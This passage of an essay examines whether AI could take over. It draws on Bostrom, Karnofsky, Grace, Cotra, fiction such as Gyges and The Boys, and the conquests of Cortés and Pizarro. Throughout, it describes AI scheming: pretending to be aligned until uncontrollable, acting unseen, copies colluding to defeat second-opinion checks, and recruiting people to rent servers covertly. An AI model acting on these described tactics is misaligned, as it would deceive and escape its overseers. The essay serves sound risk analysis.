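An AI would not have to start with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research could use it to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of the improving. It acquires whichever superpowers it lacks, makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice. When it is ready, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist. Much of this scenario depends on intelligence amplification, because that is how the AI gets the other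 superpowers.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expected the relation between a superintelligence and a person to be like that between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith made a similar objection using chimpanzees and mice.

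### Copies that never sleep

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people to become far more powerful than them. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two of his forms of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is especially good at work that can be split into parts, and it improves if someone adds more intellects or organises them better. A hospital is a modest human example, since no single surgeon or pharmacist could do everything it does.

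An AI with ordinary human abilities would be well suited to gaining power. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, but an engineer can copy a trained AI as soon as there is a computer to run it on. The copies don't sleep, and they can work much faster than people. They also start with the same knowledge and habits, so they need to explain less to one another than new colleagues do, although each still has to report what it finds.

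In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He supposed that the first AI able to do any job a remote worker can do would appear around 2036, and that training it would take far more computing power than running it. From Cotra's estimates of both amounts, he calculated that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

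Karnofsky had to guess how large a future training run would be. It is now possible to start from a real data centre instead. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose that:

- each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment;
- each chip produces 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, divided among the copies it runs;
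- each copy produces 50 tokens per second, which is more than ten times as fast as most people talk.

The number of copies is then

(946,000 kW / 2 kW) × (1,000 / 50) = 473,000 × 20 ≈ 9.5 million

Only the first number comes from Epoch, and the rest are round figures chosen for illustration. If each chip produced 100 tokens per second instead of 1,000, there would be under a million copies. On the original assumptions, 9.5 million copies working 168 hours a week would work as many hours as 40 million people working 40 hours each, which is more people than have jobs in the United Kingdom. This comparison ignores any speed advantage the copies might have.

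Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that slow software or the physical world may limit it. For example, a model running biology experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

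The calculation also leaves out how good each copy is at its job. Nine million mediocre chemists may not be able to do what one excellent chemist can. The owners of a data centre also want to use it themselves, so a misaligned AI would have to take it over or do its own work there unnoticed.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a company hires a million people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to betray it. If these chances are independent, the company should expect about a thousand traitors, and will almost certainly have between 800 and 1,200. The other 999,000 or so employees can monitor them.

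Now suppose the company instead runs a million copies of one AI, and there is a one in a thousand chance that training made this AI willing to betray the company. The expected number of traitors is still a thousand, but there will almost certainly be none. If there are any, all million copies may be traitors.

Precautions that rely on a second opinion work less well when both opinions come from copies of the same AI. A bank may require two employees to open the vault. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is one in a million. With two copies of the same AI, the chance that both are dishonest could still be one in a thousand, because they could share the same flaw.

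Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes one way training could produce such a flaw. If human judges reward the answers they think are correct, they will sometimes reward a mistake they share, so a system that says whatever the judges will believe gets better marks than one that tells the truth. Every copy of the finished model would have the same tendency.

Using several models would help, but perhaps not much. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Models from different companies might also share some flaws if the companies trained them on similar data with similar methods.

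The contrast between AI copies and people is less sharp than the example of the company suggests. Copies receive different instructions and read different documents, so a flaw that appears only in certain circumstances will not affect them all at once. People's flaws are not fully independent either, since fear or propaganda can lead millions to do wrong together. Copying also helps with safety, because whatever testers learn about one copy is likely to be true of the others, and engineers can correct every copy overnight, far faster than anyone could retrain a country's accountants. This advantage disappears if the flaw appears only when the AI has a good chance of winning, because testers would never see it.

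### Genius in the Stone Age

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains. Grace thinks this gives too much credit to individual intelligence, and that people are powerful mainly because they share their small discoveries and save them up over generations. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can get drinks from across the oceans almost entirely because of other people's intelligence.

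If Grace is right, an AI twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good as everyone else's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that people who expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

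Grace also doubts that intelligence usually beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Her rough figures suggest that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She uses chess to answer the objection that people's abilities are too similar for these comparisons to show much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the rough guesses she found put an amateur only 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random.

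Her point about culture can also support the opposite conclusion. An AI doesn't start in the Stone Age, because it can learn from much of what people have written. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge, which might make them even better placed to compete with us than the usual argument from intelligence implies. A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book similarly argued that if people became powerful by getting better at passing on knowledge, something that did this much better than people could be very powerful. A master carpenter needs years to teach an apprentice, while an AI can pass on all its skills when someone copies it.

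Another participant noted that humans had already spread across the planet in the Palaeolithic, which chimpanzees never did. Those humans already had clothes, fire and stone tools, so their success doesn't separate the effects of brains and culture very well. It does suggest that a difference in ability can start to matter before a species has accumulated much culture.

The Manhattan Project is a good reason to doubt that one clever AI could become far more powerful than everyone else, but a weaker reason to doubt that nine million copies could. Grace says that only an entity on the scale of a society should be expected to achieve what a society can, and a data centre full of AIs might be such an entity. She thinks the outcome would probably depend on how much thinking the AIs did in total. AIs that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the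 world, while AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. There is much room for disagreement about systems between those two levels.

She allows for another exception in fields where the best individual matters more than the total amount of effort. If the hardest mathematical problems that anyone can solve are at level 9, having a billion people who can solve them may not help with level 10. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would overtake all of humanity at once, even if it were only slightly better than the best mathematician.

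### People with AI tools

Grace thinks it is misleading to compare a future AI with people who lack AI tools, because people will have them too. She imagined an AI in late 2022 that made art on its own initiative. It would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the most advanced agents, those agents might never gain an overwhelming lead.

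An agent would still have some advantages over a person using tools. There may be no tool that does the same job. An agent can also keep the final goal in mind at every step, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Grace compares this last advantage to mental arithmetic. People who can multiply quickly in their heads may save money on groceries, but they have little advantage when choosing a mortgage, because anyone can use a calculator for a decision that large. So she expects the agent's advantage to be smallest for big, slow tasks such as scientific research, and larger when events move quickly.

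There may also be limits to how much better anyone can do. Even the most intelligent player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, and Grace suspects that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. But there is usually plenty of room for improvement in a contest, such as a struggle for control of the world, where being slightly better than the opponent can decide the result.

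The comparison with tool users is reassuring only if the tools serve their users' aims. An accountant's calculator has no aims of its own, but an AI assistant that can plan an attack or a defence for her may have some. If the assistant and the hostile AI are copies of the same flawed model, she can't rely on the assistant to protect her. Karnofsky thought humans would be in the most trouble if the AIs they used for help were coordinating with the attackers. People could reduce this danger by using simpler tools or models with different origins, though these might be less capable.

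### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI may become very capable but deny that this would make it powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts, so they distinguish capability from power instead. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people's work to consist increasingly of working with AI and controlling it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI's capability from its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks come when people deploy it.

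A brilliant adviser who can't sign cheques or give orders is very capable but has little power. Grace argues that AIs could be in a similar position, because much of what a person can do in a modern society depends on being a citizen, having a job or owning property, and people may choose not to give AIs any of these. For example, an AI whose wages go to its owner will not gradually build up wealth.

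A fortune is useful only while other people recognise it. The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed what would happen if an AI made enough money trading shares to own a large part of the world's wealth. One participant thought the world would close the stock markets, and joked that anyone buying shares afterwards would have to sign for them in person, "in blood so they can check you are not a robot".

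The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some capabilities let an AI gain power without permission. Hacking and social manipulation are on Bostrom's list for this reason. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have these people rent servers in their own names. The authorities might then see only ordinary businesses.

People might also hand over power because doing so gives them an advantage. Karnofsky expects companies to involve AIs in high-level decisions, and thinks armies might let them operate drones. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose out to a competitor that didn't. Slow adoption may leave time to notice problems. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says they make good points about unreliable systems and slow adoption where safety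 matters, but argues that they understate how much AI could change. Since capability is different from power, we can't simply infer from an AI's cleverness that it will take over, but this distinction doesn't settle whether people will keep the power they now have.

### Would the AIs unite?

Nine million AIs would be much less dangerous if they were willing to report one another. *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* reports that Hanson considers it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single force. An AI that planned a violent takeover would have to reveal the plan to others, and any of them might report it. A system that a company has trained to detect deception has no obvious reason to help a deceptive one just because both are AIs. Companies will also look inside their own systems for signs of disloyalty, and they have little reason to let a competitor's AI do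 the same.

Suppose a plot needs 100 AIs and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. But if all 100 are copies of one model and respond in the same way, the chance that none of them reports it is 95 per cent. Hanson's argument therefore works much better for many different AIs than for many copies of one. If Kokotajlo is right that about ten minds might make most of the decisions, few minds would need to agree to a plot.

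Different AIs could also cooperate without sharing the same aims, as the powers that divided Poland did. A commenter on Hanson's argument noted that rival European colonial powers cut their native allies out of the final deals. Another commenter thought that AIs that were only as good as humans at coordinating would more likely than not stage a coup once it was likely to succeed. Karnofsky similarly points to civil wars, in which people may go from peace to fighting very quickly when they see that enough others will join them.

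These comparisons show that rivals can unite against a third party, but not how often they do. The colonial powers also allied with native states against each other, sometimes for decades. An AI that wanted only to make staples might do better by exposing a plot against people for a reward than by trusting a fellow plotter that wanted to make thumbtacks. That would depend on whether people could offer a reward worth having and whether the AI believed they would give it.

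### How far AI had come by late 2026

AIs would not need to unite if one improved itself so quickly that it left the others behind. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson put the probability of this "foom" scenario at much less than 1 per cent. It requires a technical advance that comes in one large jump, improves many abilities and stays secret within a single project. He considers each of these features rare and the combination even rarer. One reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI that became good at improving itself would make rapid progress in many areas.

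AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

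If AI self-improvement had become a runaway process, progress should be getting faster and faster. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen more quickly since April 2024 than it did before, but at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year. This is decent evidence that no runaway process had begun by September 2026, but weaker evidence about what will happen when AIs can do the parts of research that people still do, since those parts may be what now limits self-improvement.

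METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of only a few minutes. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure for Mythos might be much higher.

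Two working days is still short compared with the months or years that a takeover might require. If a plan had ten stages of that length, and the AI had an even chance of succeeding at each and couldn't recover from mistakes, the plan would work about once in a thousand attempts. In practice an AI might notice its mistakes and try again. But it would also face opponents, which METR's tasks mostly don't include, so the time horizon is weak evidence of how well an AI can strategise in Bostrom's sense.

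The evidence about hacking is more direct. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, about seven months after it first treated a model as reaching the High level. This shows how quickly a dangerous ability can develop, but not that Astra could outdo the combined efforts of the rest of the world, which Bostrom's definition requires. OpenAI has also limited access to the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests. At least for now, people are withholding power from a capable system.

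AI systems can also be unusually persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading someone to give to charity is much easier than persuading an engineer to betray her employer, particularly if colleagues have warned her that an AI may try.

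None of these results shows whether an AI could design a new weapon and get it built despite opposition, or earn and keep enough money to pay for a takeover. They also don't measure any of the six abilities on the scale Bostrom had in mind. Researchers can compare an AI with a canvasser or a skilled programmer, but they can't safely arrange a contest between an AI and the rest of the world.

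## What stories about people with extraordinary powers can show

Nobody can safely find out what an agent would do with more power than everyone else, but writers have been imagining it for more than two thousand years. Their stories can make a possibility clear, for example that a man who has always behaved well might stop if nobody could catch him. People also treat stories as evidence that something is likely, which is much harder to justify. Someone who has seen *The Terminator*, in which a military computer starts a nuclear war, may feel they know of a case where advanced AI turned out badly.

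### Generalising from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned films like *The Terminator*. Hardly any of them thought the films were prophecies, but they would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that were a historical event. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

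The main problem is that the author chooses the outcome, usually for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, which may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots but wouldn't be much fun to watch. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A studio could have made *The Terminator* just as profitably in a world where AI was harmless, so the film is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

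A storyteller also has to decide every detail. Yudkowsky wrote a parody that is unreadable because it gives probabilities instead, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent probability. Definite details make a story more vivid but also less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is about 3 per cent.

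Finally, a vivid story keeps people from considering the alternatives. Yudkowsky says that someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. A 100-bit proposition starts with odds of one to 2^100, or about one in 10^30. After 98 bits the odds are one to four, and another ten bits would make it almost certain. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out the right possibility from the others, and people who start from a film skip that step. They argue about who would win a war against robots without asking what kinds of mind an AI might have.

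Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, replied that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. The insight is often a hypothesis that the reader had never considered but should have given some probability. A perfect reasoner would have thought of it already, but people don't have time to think of everything. One reader objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future. That is probably right, but a story can still be a good place to start if we can identify what it changes about the real world and what it keeps the same.

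### A shepherd nobody can see

In book II of *The Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon tell the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that he becomes invisible when he turns it inwards. After testing this several times, he gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

Glaucon uses the story to support his theory that people accept justice as a compromise. They would most like to wrong others without being punished and least like to be wronged without being able to retaliate, so they settle for laws against wronging anyone. He asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He predicts that both men would steal from the market, sleep with anyone they liked and kill anyone they pleased. Because the ring removes the risk of detection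 without changing the man, Glaucon calls this a great proof that nobody is just willingly.

Glaucon made up the just man's behaviour as well as the ring, so the story isn't a proof. He says that he doesn't hold this view himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates eventually answers, in the passage from book X at Perseids, an online collection of classical texts, that the soul ought to do justice with or without the ring. But this is a claim about what is good for people, so it doesn't show how many of them would resist the temptation to misuse the ring.

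Some ancient philosophers dismissed the story because it was fictitious. Cicero replied, in a passage that EpicureanFriends quotes, that of course the ring was impossible, but he still wanted to know what the philosophers would do if they had it. As Woolf (2013) explains in *Cicero and Gyges*, if they said they would do whatever benefited them, they were confessing to be criminals, and if they said they wouldn't, they were conceding that some acts are wrong in themselves. St Ambrose later agreed with Cicero's opponents that the fable lacked the force of truth. He instead offered stories from the Bible as real cases of people who had resisted similar temptations.

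Cicero's question is a good one to ask yourself, although you may be wrong about the answer. Asking an AI is less useful, since a dishonest model would claim to be honest. But the story illustrates a real feature of AI, because a system that writes more code than anyone has time to read will have many chances to act unseen.

Gyges could test his ring safely, an advantage that such a system might lack. If the ring had failed, the other shepherds would only have seen him fiddling with it. An AI that misbehaves a little to find out whether anyone is watching may get caught, and its developers can set up situations in which it only appears to be unobserved. Woolf makes a related point about people. The philosopher Terence Irwin defended the story's relevance by saying that we all sometimes have a chance to do wrong with impunity, and Woolf answers that we never have the certainty of impunity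 that the ring provides.

The story also depends on human psychology. Gyges wants a queen and a throne, and Glaucon's prediction sounds plausible because we know many people who want such things. An AI might want neither, but it might also lack the conscience that could stop a human shepherd, so the story could make AI seem more or less dangerous than it is.

### A ring that changes its owner

The Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* also makes its wearer invisible, but its main power is to dominate others, and it gradually changes whoever owns it. Its maker, the tyrant Sauron, wants it back. Frodo, one of a small and unambitious people called hobbits, carries it to the volcano where he can destroy it, and then claims it for himself. The Ring is destroyed only because Gollum, a previous owner, bites it off Frodo's hand and falls into the fire with it.

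In *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*, published by the Tolkien Estate, Tolkien denied that Frodo's claiming of the Ring was a moral failure. He thought nobody could have resisted the Ring at that moment, least of all someone starving and exhausted after months of torment. If Frodo had kept it, his commands would for a long time have had to seem good to him and be for other people's benefit. Tolkien thought the wise and kindly wizard Gandalf would have been a far worse master of the Ring than Sauron. Gandalf would have gone on arranging everything for his subjects' good, as he saw it, until he made good itself detestable, according to a summary of the letter at Tolkien Gateway.

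In Tolkien's story, unlike Glaucon's, power changes the person who holds it. This illustrates the danger from people who command AI better than the danger from AI itself. Connecting a model to more computers doesn't make it self-righteous, though further training could change its aims. The fear that power would corrupt even a well-meaning owner is partly a claim about human psychology, which experiments can test.

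The Ring itself has more in common with a misaligned AI. It appears to serve its owner while remaining loyal to Sauron, and it tempts people with visions of what they could achieve with it. Tolkien wrote that it would have taken time for Frodo to control the Ring, or for the Ring to control him, which Tolkien considered the same thing. A minister who accepted an AI's advice on every decision might also find it hard to tell who was in charge.

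But the Ring corrupts people because Tolkien decided it would, and he considered other endings. He told Elgar that he had sketched several versions of the scene at the volcano, none much like the one he published. In the 1966 foreword that Daily Kos' *JRR Tolkien SLAMS the Post War World* (2014) quotes, he described how the story would have gone if he had modelled it on the Second World War. Sauron's enemies would have enslaved him and occupied his fortress, and the treacherous wizard Saruman would have made a Great Ring of his own to challenge them. Both sides would have despised the hobbits, who would not have survived for long even as slaves. The published ending is less reassuring given that Tolkien thought a real war would go differently. It also depends on there being only one Ring, whereas destroying one copy of an AI would achieve very little.

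### Two supermen

Superman and Homelander, the leading superhero in the television series *The Boys*, have almost the same powers. Both can fly, are nearly impossible to injure, and can burn through steel by looking at it. Superman grew up on a Kansas farm with kind adoptive parents, while Homelander grew up in a laboratory, and the company that created him markets him as a hero. In an early episode, Homelander accidentally wrecks the controls of a hijacked airliner, leaves everyone on board to die, and uses the crash to argue that the armed forces need superheroes.

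Comparing Superman with Homelander keeps power fixed and varies the character of the person who has it. We can easily imagine someone using godlike power to rescue people, so "anyone with godlike power is dangerous" is a substantive claim. But the two men differ in both temperament and upbringing, so we can't tell from the comparison whether growing up on the Kansas farm would have made Homelander kind. The answer can also vary with the writer. In the comic *Superman: Red Son*, the infant Superman lands in the Soviet Union instead of Kansas. He grows up well-meaning, and comes to run most of the world as a safe and orderly dictatorship that operates on dissidents' brains.

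Homelander may seem an especially good model for AI, because a company produced him, rewarded him with approval and assured the public that he was safe. For a while his colleagues restrain him by threatening to publish a recording from the airliner, because he badly wants to be loved. Eventually he tells them that if they publish it, he will have nothing left to lose. In terms of the threshold model, the recording restrains him only while he has a reputation that makes cooperation worthwhile.

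An AI might not care whether anyone loved it. It would then be harder to restrain through a need for love, but it would also lack the wounded vanity behind much of Homelander's violence. Homelander also has only one body, so people can see where he is and flee. A misaligned AI might be running in a dozen data centres while appearing to do routine work such as bookkeeping.

Writers also need to give a powerful character's opponents a chance of winning. Superman is vulnerable to kryptonite, a mineral from his home planet, and most supervillains spend too long explaining their plans. One reader of Wei Dai's post pointed out that a real version of the killer robot in *Terminator 2* would have killed the boy it was hunting as soon as it had a clear shot. The computer that sent it could also have sent a nuclear bomb. Audiences who have seen many superhuman enemies lose may come to think that such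 enemies usually do.

Fiction could also mislead people about how often power ends up in good hands. Fictional characters aren't a random sample of people with extraordinary powers, so having one kind Superman and one cruel Homelander doesn't mean that the two outcomes are equally likely. If writers started creating ten Homelanders for every Superman, we would learn something about what viewers enjoy, but not about how often powerful people are cruel.

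### Indifference on Mars

Dr Manhattan, in Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons's comic *Watchmen*, was the physicist Jon Osterman until an accident took his body apart. He put himself back together and can now rearrange matter as he likes. He works for the American government and wins the Vietnam War for it, but he gradually stops caring about people. When a colleague shoots a pregnant woman in front of him, Manhattan protests but doesn't intervene, and the colleague points out that Manhattan could have turned the bullets into mercury. He later remarks that a living body and a dead one contain the same number of particles, and he eventually moves to Mars.

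In the story, Dr Manhattan gains enormous power and loses his concern for others, but he does not come to hate them. This vividly illustrates Yudkowsky's point, which Caplan accepted, that an AI need not hate people to harm them. It may especially help readers who think a dangerous AI would have to be angry about something. Dr Manhattan's work for the government also illustrates how an agent can do what its employer wants without caring about humanity.

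Dr Manhattan, in *Watchmen*, is indifferent to almost everything, including power. He leaves the Earth alone because he has no use for it. A superintelligence built to make paperclips and indifferent to people would still have a use for the atoms they are made of. Someone who knew only *Watchmen* might wrongly expect it to go away, as Dr Manhattan does.

Dr Manhattan also regains some interest in humanity when his former girlfriend comes to Mars and he reflects on how improbable her birth was. Perhaps this was possible because he used to be human and had once cared about people. We have no reason to expect that the same reflection would work on an AI that had never cared about them. The comic is less misleading about bodies, because Dr Manhattan, like an AI, can be in several places at once. Before they separate, two of him are in bed with his girlfriend while a third works in the laboratory,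 and she is upset when she finds out.

### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Some writers on AI invent stories to isolate one difficulty, and leave out details that would only add excitement. In a 2021 guest post on Karnofsky's blog, Cotra asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult for advice and must hire someone to run the company, manage their wealth and look after them. The child must judge candidates by interviews and work trials alone, without CVs or references.

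Some applicants are Saints, who really want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and others are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Cotra considers three ways to choose between them:

- The child could ask applicants to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good.
- The child could demonstrate how to make decisions and pick the adult who copies them best. A Sycophant would then run the company as an eight-year-old would, and a Schemer would pretend to until hired.
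- The child could let each applicant run things for a while and see who gets the best results. Sycophants would make the results look good, and Schemers would behave well until the trial ended.

The child stands for the people who train an AI, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches through possible models for one that performs well. Cotra also explains how training could produce a Schemer. A model in training to design drugs might come to want knowledge of physics for its own sake, much as the chest-opening agent came to value keys. Once it realised that it was in training, it would act exactly like a Saint until the developers could no longer control it, so that they wouldn't change its aims.

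The story is useful because it leaves out almost everything that makes Homelander frightening. Nobody in it has superhuman powers, and the adults are dangerous only because they understand the tests better than the person who sets them.

The story doesn't show what proportion of the applicants are Saints. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and all of them perform perfectly in every test. If 90 are Saints, the child has a 10 per cent chance of hiring someone untrustworthy. If only 10 are Saints, the chance is 90 per cent. The test results are the same in both cases, and they don't help the child unless the untrustworthy applicants would have done worse.

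People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about what the applicants in Cotra's story are like. Cotra reports that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic, because models may act out of habit or have only short-term goals. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that developers are basically succeeding at intent alignment, and compares current AIs to the world's smartest 12-year-old, nice and somewhat naive. On this view, the child in Cotra's story should stand for AI rather than for humans. Her story can't be evidence against this view, because she made up the applicants herself.

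### Ants that get what they want

Hiring a Saint might not be enough if the Saint could do things the child couldn't imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligent AI would follow our instructions and asks whether we could give it sensible ones. We can't list options that no human could think of, so he puts humans in the AI's place. In his scenario, ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as expressed in the ants' own concepts. He writes a series of short memoirs by these humans, with different instructions in each.

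In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, and don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In the second, they have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have predicted this or understood it afterwards.

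Other memoirs describe humans who face various restrictions. Humans who may only give information can't explain a fungus to an ant. Those who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Humans who must never alter an ant hill fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants that don't know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, and decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

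Because Conitzer changes the instructions from one memoir to the next, readers can see what is lost under each restriction. He also invites them to correct any detail that matters to the outcome, which novelists rarely do. But he still chose to include the fungus, and his first set of instructions would have looked excellent if the colonies had needed only bridges.

Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will be to us as we are to ants, and he suspects that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. With enough time and help, people might be able to understand anything important an AI discovered, and they could then still take a useful part in decisions. Conitzer doubts we can be confident of this, and notes that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. His story applies only if the AI's best options are beyond human understanding, and we can't tell from the comparison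 with ants whether they will be.

### What the honest shepherd proves

Before Gyges found his ring, he looked after the king's sheep and, as far as Plato tells us, robbed nobody. An honest shepherd would have behaved that way, and so would a dishonest one who was afraid of getting caught. Good behaviour under supervision therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour without it, and one coherent example is enough to show this, because a guarantee allows no exceptions. This is the strongest conclusion about AI that we can draw from these stories, and it doesn't depend on magic rings or human psychology.

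Glaucon proposes a better test. As long as a just man is honoured for being just, he says, we can't tell whether he cares about justice or the honours. So he would give the man a reputation as the worst of men, make him suffer for it until he dies, and see whether he remains just. The equivalent for an AI would be to observe what it does when behaving well puts it at a disadvantage and it believes nobody will ever know how it behaved.

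The story gives us no reason to think that any particular well-behaved AI would act as Gyges did if it had the chance. Plato could have written it whether one shepherd in a million would kill the king or all but one would.

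## What conquests and dictatorships show

Historical cases have an advantage over stories because no author decided how they would end. But people still choose which cases to cite, and in arguments about AI they mostly cite two kinds. Some cite conquerors to show that a small force with an advantage can defeat a large society. Others cite dictators to show that rulers do terrible things when nobody can stop them. The first argument is about whether an AI could take over and the second is about how people might fare afterwards, so one could fail without the other.

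### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century to the assumption that an AI starting in a single laboratory could take over only with godlike technology. Some people assume this because they think the AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

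Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520 with heavy losses. The next year he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

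Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the large Inca empire in 1532. The empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war, in which the emperor had just defeated his brother. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor at their meeting and spent months giving orders through his captive. He eventually killed the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet. The puppet later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Spain didn't control the whole region until 1572.

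Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 so that Portugal could control the ocean's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Neither disease nor civil war helped him, but he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted only the ports.

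Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised in earlier conquests. If he is right, an AI might need only somewhat better technology and judgement than its opponents. It could start by advising one group of people, help them defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler.

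The conquerors did all this while fighting one another. Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest, but this did not save the Incas. Albuquerque eventually lost his post to rivals at home. Conflict among AIs would therefore not necessarily save people.

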